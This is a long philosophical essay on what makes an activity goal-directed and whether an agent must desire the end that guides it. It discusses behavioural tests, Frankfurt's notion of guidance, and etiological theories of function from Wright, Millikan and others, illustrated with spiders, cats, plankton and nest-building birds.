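In 1950, Gerd Sommerhoff tried to explain in general what makes a system goal-directed, whether it is a person, a creature without intentions or a machine. His central idea was that the system's responses vary with its circumstances as the goal requires, across a range of possible circumstances and not only the actual ones. For example, a cat chasing a mouse turns left when the mouse goes left, and would have turned right if the mouse had gone right.

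Ernest Nagel developed this approach in 1977. On his account, which Okasha summarises, a goal-directed system has three properties:

- **Plasticity:** the system can reach the goal by different paths and from different starting points.
- **Persistence:** when something disturbs the system, changes inside it compensate and keep it on course.
- **Orthogonality:** the compensation is not just a consequence of simple physical law. In Sommerhoff's terms, the disturbance and the response must be independent variables, so that either could have occurred without the other.

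Nagel's main example is how the human body regulates the water in its blood, with the goal of keeping the water content at 90 per cent. The figure fits plasma, the liquid part of the blood. Suppose a woman has 3,000 grams of plasma, made up of 2,700 grams of water and 300 grams of dissolved proteins and other solids. On a hot day she loses 300 grams of this water, which leaves 2,400 grams of water in 2,700 grams of plasma, or 88.9 per cent. Her kidneys hold back water, fluid moves into her blood from other tissues, and she becomes thirsty and drinks. These corrections continue until her plasma has regained the 300 grams.

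If she instead takes in so much water that her plasma gains 600 grams, the content rises to 3,300 grams in 3,600, or 91.7 per cent, and her kidneys pass extra water until the surplus is gone. Real disturbances are usually much smaller, because the corrections begin early, but the arithmetic is the same. If *d* is the water gained through the disturbance and *c* is the water gained through the correction, with losses counted as negative, the water content is

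(2,700 + *d* + *c*) / (3,000 + *d* + *c*)

and this equals 90 per cent only when *c* = −*d*. The correction therefore has to match the disturbance in size and go in the opposite direction.

The case passes all three tests. It shows plasticity because the blood returns to 90 per cent from above or below, and by several routes. It shows persistence because the corrections continue as long as she keeps sweating. It shows orthogonality because *d* does not determine *c* by physical law alone. If her kidneys had failed, she could have had the same 600-gram surplus without the correction, and the match between the two depends on how her body is organised.

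An activity can have an end even if the agent doesn't persist in it. Okasha points out that people often pursue a goal briefly and then do something else, or give up after one failure. A man who stops looking for his keys after a minute was still looking for them during that minute. To test for an end, we have to disturb the activity while it is going on, and if the agent gives up, the result may show only that the activity has stopped.

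### The marble

Hardly anyone thinks that the activity of a marble in a bowl has an end, but the marble seems to pass the same test. It rolls back to the bottom every time someone pushes it up the side, whatever the direction and even after a hundred pushes.

Nagel introduced orthogonality to exclude cases like a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl. When the marble is a small distance *x* from the bottom of a round bowl of radius *R*, gravity and the slope push it back with a force of about *mgx*/*R*, where *m* is its mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. As long as the bowl and gravity stay the same, the marble can't be away from the bottom without this force acting on it.

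But a given surplus of water also has a fixed result, as long as the kidneys and the rest of the body are in a given state. We can break this connection by damaging the kidneys, just as we can break the marble's by flattening the bowl. Whether a disturbance and its correction are independent therefore depends on what we hold fixed, and the requirement includes no rule for choosing. Okasha calls orthogonality somewhat obscure and concludes that no version of the account excludes the marble while also handling the other difficult cases.

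Rosenblueth and colleagues exclude the marble differently. They apply the word "purposeful" only to active behaviour, in which the object itself is the source of the energy, and the marble gets the energy for its return from the hand that pushed it up. But this criterion excludes too much. They classify a bird's soaring flight as passive because the bird controls energy that remains outside it, yet a soaring bird can steer toward its nest.

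For Russell, directed activity persists actively and uses alternative means when it meets difficulties, whereas a stone rolls until it reaches the bottom of the hill or something stops it. If we glue a ridge inside the bowl, the marble comes to rest against it, but a cat would go around. Looking for alternative means is the most useful repair in practice, though it doesn't give us a definition, because a simple regulator such as a thermostat has only one method. We can also compare a living creature with a dead one, which is impossible with marbles. A dead spider on the same slope, in the same wind, is subject to the same outside forces as a live one. If only the live spider ends up at the fly, those forces don't explain its arrival.

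### When the goal is missing

Okasha uses the example of a salmon returning from the sea to the stream where it hatched to argue against attempts to define goal-directedness by feedback alone. If the stream has dried up, the salmon still seems to be heading there, but it receives no signals from the stream and will never arrive.

A natural repair is to ask what the salmon would do if the stream were still there. We can push the fish off its route halfway home and see whether it returns, and we can watch other salmon whose streams still flow. This works fairly well because the stream once existed and we know how salmon find such streams, but it works less well for a goal that never existed. An explorer who sails west to find a city of gold would go to the city if it were there, but a spice merchant on the next ship would also change his plans and go there, so what each man would do doesn't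 tell us which of them is looking for gold.

The other repair is to look inside the agent. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a goal-directed process is guided by an evolved program, encoded mainly in the genes, which contains the goal. The program exists before the process begins, whether or not the goal is ever reached. Okasha rejects this as at best a metaphor, because genes react to their surroundings and are not a fixed set of instructions. He finds it more promising to suppose that the agent has an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal. Such a state can represent something that does not exist, such as a dried-up stream or an imaginary city.

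This handles missing goals well, but it creates a problem for the present question. If guidance by an end is defined partly as representing that end, a spider without representations could never be a counterexample to the requirement for full desire, however skilfully it walked around twigs. It seems better to treat an agent's behaviour as evidence of guidance and a representation as one possible explanation of that behaviour. Nagel went further and wanted a purely behavioural definition, partly because nobody can observe the supposed program. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how we find out that it is. His reply is fair, so passing the behavioural test is good evidence of guidance but not the same as guidance.

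### When several goals fit

The spider's path to the fly also takes it to a small dark object, a meal, and a spot ten centimetres north of where it started. Its behaviour is equally consistent with any of these being its goal. Okasha regards this as the basic problem for any behavioural account, because what a system actually does leaves its goal heavily underdetermined.

When an activity could lead to several outcomes at once, we can test which one guides it by changing the situation so that they no longer occur together. If we move the fly and the spider follows, we can rule out the spot ten centimetres north as the spider's end. If we replace the fly with a dark bead and the spider approaches in the same way, its end is probably not a meal as such, though it might have mistaken the bead for one. Larry Wright proposed a similar experiment with artificial light to find out what end plankton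 pursue when they rise and sink. We could also test why the flicker laid seventy-one eggs. She may lay until there are enough eggs in the nest or until she feels enough of them beneath her, and we might find out which by using wooden eggs of different sizes.

Experiments like these rule out some possible ends, but they can't always identify a single one. A cat that catches the last mouse in a barn also makes the barn free of mice, and no disturbance will bring about the first outcome without the second. Okasha allows that hypothetical behaviour may help a little, but prefers to appeal to internal factors. A counterexample may not need a unique answer, though. If neither outcome matters to the agent, the case is a counterexample whichever one is the end. The difficulty is serious only when the agent wants one of the remaining outcomes and not the others, because then whether the case is a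 counterexample depends on which outcome is the end.

Okasha also mentions evidence that people, from a young age, see intention and purpose where there is none. He suggests that the processes we call goal-directed may have little in common except how they seem to us. A judge can partly guard against this bias by writing down, before each disturbance, what the creature should do if E is its end and what it should do if E is not. If the prediction based on E turns out wrong, that counts against E, however purposeful the creature looks.

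### Whose guidance it is

A person's pupils widen when the light fades and narrow when it brightens. This adjustment compensates for changes in the light, so it passes the behavioural test. Most people have no desire that their pupils let in a certain amount of light, and many don't know that pupils adjust at all. If the adjustment counted as the person's activity, it would easily refute the desire requirement.

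Harry Frankfurt used the example of widening pupils in *The Problem of Action* (1978) to show that a movement can be purposive without being guided by the agent. He called a movement purposive when its course is subject to adjustments that compensate for interfering forces, and when whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments. Di Nucci quotes this definition at length in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013). The second condition serves much the same purpose as orthogonality. Frankfurt then distinguished purposive movements that the agent guides from those guided by some mechanism with which we can't identify the agent. The widening of a person's pupils is of the second kind. So is the regulation of her blood, except for the part she carries out by going to get a drink, and she normally wants the drink.

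Frankfurt argued against the view, associated with Davidson, that a movement is an action because of the mental states that caused it. He thought that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the agent is guiding it as it occurs. Davidson's own example of a climber shows why one might think so. The climber wants to be rid of the man on the other end of his rope and intends to loosen his hold. The intention makes him so nervous that his hands slip, and the man falls. The climber wanted this outcome and his intention caused it, but he didn't guide his hands toward it. If the rope had caught on a rock, his nervousness would not have made him free it.

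### The coasting driver

A driver whose car is rolling downhill may be so satisfied with its speed and direction that he never touches the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt argued that he is still guiding the car, because he is prepared to intervene if necessary and in a position to do so more or less effectively. If he were asleep, the car might take the same path, but he would not be guiding it.

The example matters for the behavioural test because it shows that an undisturbed activity may give no sign of guidance. The two cars may look alike until a dog runs into the road. The example also shows that being prepared to intervene is not enough for guidance. If someone has secretly jammed the steering and cut the brakes, the driver may feel as much in charge as before, but on Frankfurt's account he no longer guides the car. Di Nucci argues elsewhere that this is hard to reconcile with Frankfurt's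 1969 argument against the principle that a person is responsible for what he did only if he could have done otherwise.

Alfred Mele objects that the driver could not be satisfied with the car's movement unless he had some desire or intention about it. In a normal case the driver coasts because he wants to, and Mele sees no obstacle to treating that desire as a cause of the coasting. Di Nucci replies that Mele shows only that we *may* attribute such a state to the driver, when he needs to show that we must. Perhaps the driver intends only to get home and lets the car roll because rolling doesn't interfere with getting there. He then has no intention to avoid coasting, but it doesn't follow that he intends to coast.

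Di Nucci's answer may save Frankfurt's view of action, but it doesn't help an opponent of the desire requirement. The end of the drive is to get home, and Di Nucci describes the driver as intending to get there. The driver may lack a separate intention to coast, but coasting is at most a means. The requirement is also met as long as the driver has the desire, whether or not it causes the movement, so Mele could lose the argument about causes and still be right that this driver wants something.

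### What the spider shows

The contrast between guiding one's movements and merely undergoing them is not peculiar to human beings. When a spider walks toward its prey it guides its legs, and when its legs contract because they have touched something toxic it does not. Frankfurt used spiders to argue that intention can't be what distinguishes action in general. Butterfill, in *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, reconstructs the argument as follows:

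1. There is a contrast in the lives of spiders between actions and mere happenings.
2. The contrast in the lives of human beings is the same.
3. Spiders don't have intentions and don't deliberate about what to do.
4. So intention can't explain the contrast in spiders (from 1 and 3).
5. So intention can't explain the contrast in human beings (from 2 and 4).

If the argument succeeds, it shows that a creature can guide what it does without intending anything, but not that it can do so without desiring anything. That conclusion would require replacing the third premise with the claim that spiders have no desires, which needs its own support. Many philosophers think of an intention as part of a plan or as the result of practical reasoning. A creature could be incapable of planning or practical reasoning and still want a fly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that describes Frankfurt's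 spider even says that its movements have an aim "for the spider". That may be true even if the spider doesn't desire what it aims at, but the example doesn't settle whether it does.

The original third premise is also open to question. Butterfill draws on *Spider Cognition* (2011), a review by Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross that describes experiments on *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders. A *Portia* at the top of a pole could see a lure on one of two ramps, but lost sight of it after climbing down. It then had to choose the correct route from the ground, which sometimes meant walking past the wrong one or starting out in the opposite direction. The spiders chose correctly significantly more often than not, even though they had never used these routes before. Jackson and Cross describe this as an ability to plan ahead, though other researchers explain such detours by a simple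 visual rule of thumb. Butterfill says that even planning might not amount to intention, but he thinks it foolish to assume we know that spiders lack intentions.

He then presents a dilemma. If spiders have intentions, the third premise is false. If they don't, some other kind of state guides their movements, and we lose our grounds for saying that the contrast in spiders is the same as the contrast in us. The second half of the dilemma seems weaker than the first. Frankfurt could reply that the contrast in both cases lies in the agent's readiness to correct its movements, and different states can produce that readiness, just as a watch can run on a spring or a battery.

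### Guidance as control

Frankfurt left it unclear what makes guidance the agent's own. An internal cause isn't enough, since the reflex that widens the pupils has one too. In *Guidance of Visual Attention*, Buehler requires any theory of action to explain when we can attribute guidance to the whole individual, in ants and sharks as well as in people. He argues that theories based on intention or reflection leave out too many animals. Theories based on goals do better with animals, but they don't explain which inner goals belong to the individual. When a woman reaches for an apple, her motor system computes how far each finger should bend, and these target positions are goals of her motor system but not obviously her own.

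Buehler's own answer begins with visual attention in primates. A macaque searching a bush for berries guides its attention from place to place, but a bright object that suddenly appears captures its attention. Psychologists attribute the captured shift to a system that reacts rapidly to conspicuous stimuli and is hard to suppress. Buehler argues that a central executive system controls the guided shifts. This system coordinates information from different senses and capacities, switches between tasks, keeps relevant memories active and inhibits distractions.

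For other creatures, Buehler offers only the conjecture that an individual guides an act when a central structure that unifies its capacities controls the act. He adds that such structures need not be psychological. If he is right, we could find out that a spider guides its own walk by finding a structure that coordinates its sight, legs and other capacities, without finding a desire. That would leave room for a counterexample to the view that an agent must desire the end that guides its activity. But Buehler does not claim to have shown that guidance requires central control even in primates, and his proposal allows a spider's central structure to contain desires.

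McAdam's (2007) answer to the same question, in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, favours the desire requirement. He compares an agent to a football team. When one player throws the ball and another catches it and runs into the end zone, the whole team scores, because the rules give each player a role in what the team does. Similarly, a movement caused by one part of an agent counts as the agent's own if that part's function is to produce behaviour that serves the agent's overall ends. McAdam argues that in human beings the part with this function is the faculty of desire, which tracks what is good for the agent and moves the agent toward it.

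However, the general account doesn't require desire, since McAdam also applies it to robots and teams. It requires a part with the right function. It is a further claim that in living things this part is always a faculty of desire, and for spiders that is close to the claim in dispute.

Joshua Shepherd treats control as a matter of degree. Roughly, an agent has more control the more reliably it can make its behaviour match its plan or intention across a range of circumstances. This suggests repeating and varying a disturbance, because a single successful detour might be luck. But Shepherd's account requires the agent to have a plan or intention, so it is a poor guide to creatures that may have neither.

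In *A Control Theory of Action*, Kelley defines action as movement that the mover controls, and focuses on actions that count as successes by the agent's own standards. A sunflower that grows toward the sun is not acting, even if its growth is goal-directed, because that growth involves no psychological or representational states. A frog catching a fly may be acting, although it can't correct its tongue's course. Kelley's notion of control is therefore narrower than guidance in that it excludes the sunflower, and broader in that it may include the frog.

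Her account bears most directly on the requirement in listing desires as only one source of aims, alongside intentions, judgements about what one ought to do, and motor representations, which specify how a movement should go. An agent might then control a movement whose aim came from a motor representation rather than a desire. But Buehler's point about the apple applies here, so anyone who offers such a movement as a counterexample has to show that the aim belonged to the creature and not just to its motor system.

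## Finding the end from a history of selection

Interfering with an activity can leave several candidates for its end. Another way to find the end is to ask why creatures of that kind do it at all. If spiders walk toward flies because earlier spiders that did so ate better and left more young, then the walking is for getting food, and we can say so without knowing what any spider wants. Philosophers call theories that identify ends from such a history etiological, from the Greek word for cause. These theories were developed mainly to explain the functions of organs, so we have to ask whether they also identify the ends that guide activities.

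### Wright's two formulas

A heart pumps blood and also makes a throbbing sound, but only the pumping seems to be its function. *Function and Teleology* presents the etiological explanation, which is that pumping, unlike the sound, accounts for why creatures have hearts, just as clearing water accounts for why the manufacturer put wipers on a windshield.

Larry Wright turned this idea into a formula in his article "Functions" (1973), which Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits with decisively reorienting the debate. The function of X is Z if and only if:

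1. Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

In *Teleological Explanations* (1976), Wright gave a parallel formula for behaviour. A creature S does B for the sake of a goal G if and only if:

1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Neither formula mentions desire. A cat stalks for the sake of catching birds if stalking tends to result in catches and the cat stalks because of this.

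Wright's formula explains a cat's stalking by the fact that stalking *tends* to result in catches. This is already true when the cat sets off and remains true if the bird gets away. On this account, explaining an activity by its end doesn't require a later event, which may never happen, to cause an earlier one.

It is less clear how a tendency can make a particular cat stalk. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* discusses a similar problem that Robert Cummins raised about organs. A heart can't pump until it is there, so its pumping seems irrelevant to how it got there. The natural answer is that *earlier* hearts pumped blood and so kept alive the ancestors who passed hearts on. But Wright denied that "because X does Z" means "because things like X have done Z in the past". Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, objects that Wright never explains how one present fact could cause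 another. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, replies that the tendency of Xs to bring about Z is a timeless fact about what causes what, not a fact about the present, and argues that such facts can help explain present conditions. Even if Koons is right, someone judging a case has to find out whether this cat stalks *because* stalking tends to work, and the obvious evidence is that it worked before.

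Wright's formula for functions also seems to cover too much if it doesn't refer to the past. In an example that Koons discusses, ice in a rock crevice keeps the crevice open, and the ice is there because it does so. Under the formula, keeping the crevice open would be the function of the ice.

*Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior* objects that the formula for behaviour also covers too little, because it can't account for some behaviour directed toward impossible goals. Suppose a man spends years trying to build a perpetual motion machine. Nothing he does tends to produce one, yet we know what he is trying to make, apparently because we know what he wants. So some ends seem to depend on desire, but it doesn't follow that all of them do.

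### Proper functions and normal conditions

In Ruth Millikan's theory, a thing's proper function always depends on its history. Roughly, a thing can have F as its proper function in two ways. It can be a copy of earlier things that did F, and exist because they did. Or it can be the product of something that has F as its own proper function and normally does F by making such products. Millikan calls this second kind of function derived. She applies the theory to organs, instinctive and learned behaviour, words, customs and tools.

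The theory excludes the ice because it is not a copy of earlier ice that kept crevices open. It also explains how an activity can have an end that it usually fails to reach. Wright starts with successful behaviour and extends his account to failures by speaking of what behaviour "tends" to bring about. Millikan thinks any threshold for how strong the tendency has to be would be arbitrary. Even if most mating displays attract nobody, they are still for attracting mates, because the earlier displays that did attract mates explain why animals now perform them.

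When we say what an animal tends to do, we also assume suitable conditions. A mouse tends to run from a cat, but not when it is under water or has just swallowed cyanide. Millikan shows how hard it is to say what the normal conditions for running are without mentioning the past. They can't be the conditions that mice are in on average, because if someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the normal behaviour of the remaining mouse would be to explode. They can't be the best conditions for mice either, because those include a world without cats. She concludes that they must be something like the conditions in which running away helped earlier mice survive.

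Karen Neander defended a similar theory, but as an analysis of what modern biologists mean by "function". Millikan offers a theory of what functions turn out to be, much as a chemist does in saying that water is H₂O, and doesn't try to capture what people mean by the word. On Neander's account, the function of a part is whatever earlier parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors spread their genes and so led natural selection to favour the genotype responsible for the part. Critics had objected that William Harvey discovered what the heart is for in the seventeenth century, long before anyone had heard of natural selection. Neander replied that biologists today need not mean what Harvey meant. Unlike Millikan's account, hers doesn't cover a habit that a single animal learns, because it refers to genotypes.

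### An example with numbers

In this invented example, a population of small birds builds 1,000 nests each year. The birds line 100 of the nests with feathers and the other 900 with dry grass. Five chicks hatch in each nest, and several cold nights follow. On average, three of the five chicks survive in a feather-lined nest and two in a grass-lined one. The survivors inherit their parents' way of lining a nest, and each has the same chance of getting one of next year's 1,000 nest sites. To keep the arithmetic simple, each bird builds only once.

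| Generation | Nests lined with feathers | Surviving chicks from feather nests | Surviving chicks from grass nests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 143 | 429 | 1,714 |
| 3 | 200 | 600 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 273 | 818 | 1,455 |
| 5 | 360 | 1,080 | 1,280 |

If *p* is the proportion of feather nests in one generation, the proportion in the next is 3*p*/(3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)). By the eleventh generation, about 865 of the 1,000 nests contain feathers.

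To find the function of the feathers, we need to know which of their effects caused them to spread. Suppose feathers also make a nest paler, but in years without cold nights, three chicks in five survive in both kinds of nest, so the proportion of feather nests stays the same even though feather nests are paler. The feathers therefore spread because they kept chicks warm. Keeping chicks warm is their selected-effect function, the past effect that explains why the birds still use them.

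The comparison with grass matters too, because the standard formulation Buller gives requires selection for the trait over alternatives. If every bird had always used feathers, there would have been no such selection, even if the feathers had saved just as many chicks.

The calculation does not depend on what the birds want. A bird may pick up feathers because she likes soft things, or because seeing a feather in spring makes her carry it home. Selection takes the same course as long as she lines her nest in the same way, so the lining has acquired an end whether or not any bird wanted it.

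But this is a counterexample to the desire requirement only if the end also *guides* the lining. Suppose we put heating pads under some of the nests. If the birds there bring fewer feathers, and bring more when we cool the nests, then warmth guides the lining. If they bring the same number whatever we do, warmth explains why the birds use feathers but doesn't guide their work. The numbers in the table could be the same either way, so we can't tell from a history of selection alone whether warmth guides the lining. We have to disturb the activity to find out, and if warmth does guide it, we still have to find out whether the birds want warmth.

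Allen and Bekoff, in *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*, distinguish function from natural design. Scratching fleas may be one function of a dog's paws, but they wouldn't say the paws are *designed* for it unless they are specially adapted for it. Natural design requires a history in which selection progressively modified a trait so that it performed its function better. If ancestral birds used the same number of feathers in all weathers, and their descendants came to use more in the cold, that would be evidence of design and also of guidance. If birds that used feathers merely outbred those that used grass, that would be evidence only of function.

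A history of selection can still help when disturbing the activity leaves more than one possible end, as with a cat that catches the last mouse in a barn. If cats hunt because hunting fed their ancestors, that history is evidence that the end is the meal rather than an empty barn. If farmers had instead spent centuries keeping and breeding the cats that cleared their barns best, the history would be evidence for the empty barn.

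### Selection within a lifetime

An act can also acquire a function within one animal's life. A cat shut in a box may scratch, bite the bars and push its paws through the gaps until it happens to pull a loop that opens the door. After many trials in the same box, it pulls the loop almost at once. It does so because earlier pulls opened the door, so that effect plays the same role here as the survival of the chicks.

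Behaviourist psychologists thought that this process gave the cat no goal. In their view, as Blaisdell (2008) explains in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, the consequences of an act only strengthened the connection between a stimulus and a response, and what the act achieved was "irrelevant from the cat's (or rat's) point of view". But if Wright's "because" can refer to past successes, the cat pulls the loop for the sake of opening the door. *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* accepts that some behaviour learned through reward is goal-directed on Wright's analysis, but adds that the way common sense treats certain counterexamples suggests a close connection between having a goal and having beliefs and desires.

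The conflict is partly about words. The behaviourists could accept that opening the door is the function of the cat's pulling, but they would deny that it guides the pulling. We could test this by disconnecting the loop from the door and connecting a lever beside the loop instead. If the cat goes on pulling the loop and never tries anything else, the behaviourists' account fits well. If it soon starts trying other things, getting out is a better candidate for the end that guides it, and the cat may also want to get out.

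Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), used learning to explain how an inner state could cause a movement because of what the state is about. Suppose some state of the cat's brain occurs when the loop is in view. If the cat then pulls the loop, the door opens and the cat gets fish. The reward strengthens the link between the state and the movement, so the state now makes the cat pull. The state came to cause the movement because it indicated the loop, and Dretske holds that it thereby acquires the function of indicating the loop. Something with a function can fail to perform it, so the state can be wrong, for example when it responds to a piece of string.

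However, a result can strengthen a link only if the animal is receptive to that result, as a hungry cat is to fish. Dretske identifies the most basic desires with these states of receptivity. On his account, learning through reward starts with a desire, so a learned act can be a counterexample only if the agent no longer has that desire when it acts.

A man who has driven to his office every weekday for ten years sets off for the beach on a Saturday and absent-mindedly takes the road to work. His turn toward the office has the function of getting him there, though he doesn't want to go there. But the goal of reaching the office probably doesn't guide his driving. If he found the usual road closed, he would probably remember the beach rather than look for another way to work. The familiar series of turns seems to guide him instead. Experimenters can use outcome devaluation to test whether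 an outcome guides an animal's behavior, such as a rat's lever pressing.

Justin Garson's theory covers both kinds of selection. He holds that a trait's function is an effect that explains why the trait multiplied, or simply persisted, in a population when others did not. A connection between nerve cells therefore has a function if it lasts because of what it does while others wither. Garson also requires that members of the population affect one another's chances of persisting or multiplying, because otherwise hard stones on a beach would have a function just for outlasting soft ones. The cat's scratching, biting and pulling meet this requirement, because time spent on one leaves less for the others. But what persists inside the cat is a set of connections in its nervous system, and their function isn't automatically the cat's own end.

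### Teleologists and Mentalists

Human actions also have histories, but people can usually say what they want, so we might expect a theory based on selection to compete with one based on desire in explaining what they do. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, compares the two approaches using the example of Ashwin, who buys lilies for Sarah to cheer her up. She might like lilies, or she might appreciate being given any flowers. Either fact would justify buying the lilies, but Ashwin's reason may be only one of them. Butterfill asks what makes it his reason.

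The philosophers he calls Mentalists answer that it depends on Ashwin's state of mind. In the simplest version, Sarah's liking lilies is his reason because he acts on the belief that she likes them. Those he calls Teleologists answer that it depends on the function of the action. On Millikan's version, which Butterfill simplifies, earlier gifts of lilies cheered people up, and these successes explain why Ashwin now buys some. If they succeeded partly because the people liked lilies, then Sarah's liking lilies is a normal condition for his action to succeed, and this makes it his reason. (Rowland Stout, another Teleologist, looks to what an action is suited to bring about and not to its history.)

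Teleologists and mentalists can agree about Ashwin's reason in every case and still disagree about whether his reason explains his belief or the reverse. Teleologists can use his reason to explain his belief. On their account, he believes that Sarah likes lilies because he is in a state that leads to successful action, in the normal way, when she does like them. Mentalists can't explain belief this way without circularity, because they have already used his belief to explain his reason.

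The Teleologist's argument about Ashwin starts from the same premise as the Mentalist's, that he intends to cheer Sarah up, so it doesn't challenge the desire requirement. The function of his action explains why lilies are an appropriate means, but his end comes from his own purpose. The unreflective actions that Butterfill thinks Teleologists explain best also involve desire. A woman who runs for the last bus may not know whether she hopes to reach it before it leaves or to make the driver wait, but she still wants to catch it. Butterfill gives good grounds for thinking that an agent can pursue an end without being aware of its reasons, but this doesn't show that an agent can pursue an end without desiring it.

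Butterfill doesn't think the Teleologist can explain every action. Tom overtakes recklessly to impress Ayesha, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. According to Butterfill, there are no normal conditions for this action to succeed, so the Teleologist can't count it as purposive. Millikan might reply that Tom's overtaking is like a broken can opener, which is still for opening cans. This may give the overtaking a purpose, but we need to mention what Tom knew to explain why he is irrational and not just unlucky. On either account he wants to impress Ayesha, so he satisfies the desire requirement.

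Millikan claims more than Butterfill's Teleologist has to. She holds that conscious purposes and intentions have proper functions that match their contents, so Ashwin's intention to cheer Sarah up has the function of making her more cheerful. If she is right, a history of selection explains how Ashwin's desire comes to be directed at its object, so in cases like his it isn't an alternative to desire. An opponent of the requirement needs an activity that selection has directed toward an end other than through a desire for that end. The birds' lining of their nests may be such an activity, but only if warmth guides it.

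### The plankton

Wright thought that an activity's goal can differ from its function. His example was the freshwater plankton that he proposed to test with artificial light. These plankton move up and down over the course of the day. He thought that the goal of this movement was to keep the light around them roughly constant, and that its function was to give them a constant supply of oxygen, whose level normally varies with sunlight.

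Okasha points out that light is the main cue for the movement, but the advantage that explains the movement is more likely to be something that varies with light, such as safety from predators. He therefore accepts that a behaviour's function can be a correlate of its goal. He is less sure of Wright's further claim that the function may be a *consequence* of the goal. If a behaviour leads to a goal and the goal leads to some benefit, the goal was useful as a step towards that benefit, so we can call it a function too.

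Safety may be more than a correlate of dim light. Fish that hunt by sight find it harder to see plankton in the dark, so staying in dim light is a way of staying safe. If so, Okasha's own reasoning lets us count staying in dim light as a function of the movement, and the goal and the function no longer differ. Wright's version, in which oxygen merely varies along with sunlight, separates them more clearly, but the biology doesn't support it.

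In either version, selection gives the movement a function that may not guide it. We could test whether it does by keeping the light constant and adding or removing fish. If the plankton stay where they are, safety doesn't guide them, even if it explains why they move each day. If they go deeper in water that has held fish, under the same light, safety becomes a more plausible guiding end. Selection can produce this behavior without the plankton wanting to be safe, so safety could be an end of their activity without being one they desire.

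### Remote ends

Lining a nest with feathers keeps chicks warm, which helps them survive to breed, so it also leads to grandchildren. Every behaviour that natural selection has preserved leads to descendants in one way or another. If each effect along the way counted as an end that guides the behaviour, a man who ate his lunch would be doing it to have descendants, and anyone who ate without wanting children would be a counterexample to the claim that an agent must desire the end that guides its activity.

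Okasha observes that singling out one effect in a long causal chain as *the* function is partly a matter of convention. We therefore can't determine from the history of selection alone which effect is the end. A better reason for choosing an effect is that it guides the activity. If reproduction guided people's sexual behaviour, they would tend to lose interest in sex when they knew it could not lead to a child, but many take precautions against conceiving. Reproduction helps explain why these people have sexual desires, but it is not an end that guides their behaviour. A couple trying for a baby do have reproduction as their end, and they want it.

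### New acts and old functions

The first bird to line her nest with feathers kept her chicks just as warm as her descendants kept theirs. But her lining couldn't have warmth as a selected-effect function, because no earlier lining of that kind had kept any chicks warm. Koons makes this objection to Millikan's theory in general. He adds that, on this theory, even a gadget that does exactly what its inventor designed it to do would have no function until its success led people to make more like it.

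The objection is sound for the bird if her behaviour came from a chance mutation, but it seems wrong about the gadget, because Millikan allows for derived functions. She says that something built on an entirely new principle can be a can opener, even if it doesn't work. It gets its function from the inventor's intention, which has a function of its own.

Derived functions also cover many new acts by animals. Suppose a crow bends a piece of wire and uses it to hook food out of a tube, which no crow has done before. If the crow's ability to solve problems has the function of producing acts that get food, the act inherits the function of getting food, and selection has indirectly given it an end. But we would expect an animal that can invent a means to food to represent the food and want it. New acts are therefore unlikely to provide good examples of ends without desires. The first bird to use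 feathers is no better as an example, because selection gave her act no end.

Koons also objects that, on Millikan's theory, a function once acquired can never disappear, so the useless eyes of cave fish would still be for seeing. In 1994 Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed solving this problem by counting only recent selection. If the springs in the example became so mild that feathers no longer saved any chicks, the lining would eventually stop being for warmth, even if the birds kept adding it.

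### A creature with no history

Millikan herself presents the hardest case for her theory, a thought experiment in which scattered molecules come together by cosmic accident and form an exact double of you. Because the double has no ancestors and nobody made it, on her theory its heart does not have the function of pumping blood, nor does its scratching have the function of relieving an itch.

She accepts this result. The double is like fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means. She argues that in the real world, nothing as complex and well organised as a living body has ever appeared without a history of selection. A suitable set of dispositions is a reliable sign of purpose, but it is not what purpose is, just as turning litmus paper red is a sign of acidity but not what acidity is. She adds that nothing about the double could count as a defect or a failure, because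 it is not supposed to do anything.

This is easier to accept for the double's heart than for its behaviour. Suppose the double reaches for a glass, finds that someone has moved it, and moves its hand to follow. It adjusts its reach as you would, whatever the disturbance. Millikan has to say that the first reach, which missed the glass, was not a failure. But if guidance consists in such adjustments, the double's reach has an end, and having one does not require a history of selection.

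The double pursues an end without desiring it only if its present behaviour settles what its end is while its desires require a history, as they seem to on Millikan's theory. If history determines both ends and desires, the double has neither, and it satisfies the requirement trivially. If present organisation determines both, the double wants the glass as much as you would. Someone who proposes a counterexample of this kind therefore has to explain why desires need a past when ends do not.

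## Finding the end without a history

The accidental double has no past, but it still adjusts its reach when someone moves its glass. Anyone who thinks that this reach has an end must find that end in facts about the present. Several philosophers have offered such accounts, mostly for organs, and they disagree about which present facts matter. These facts bear on the desire requirement only if they pick out an outcome that guides an activity.

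### Parts and wholes

Single-celled freshwater protozoans constantly take in water through their membranes. A small sac called the contractile vacuole expels the surplus, which keeps the cell from bursting. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) holds that calling this the vacuole's function explains how the organism can live in fresh water, not why it has a vacuole. More generally, he says that a part has the function of doing F in a system if it can do F there and a correct analysis of some capacity of the system appeals to the part's doing F.

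This formula doesn't refer to ancestors or benefits. Cummins supposes that flying stops helping pigeons to maintain their species, perhaps because they have food nearby and no serious predators. Their wings would still have the function of enabling flight, because they would still explain how pigeons fly. He also imagines that a stone falls from a ruined building onto a mosaic, and local people use its shadow for centuries to tell the time. Indicating the time may now be the stone's function, although nobody put it there for that purpose.

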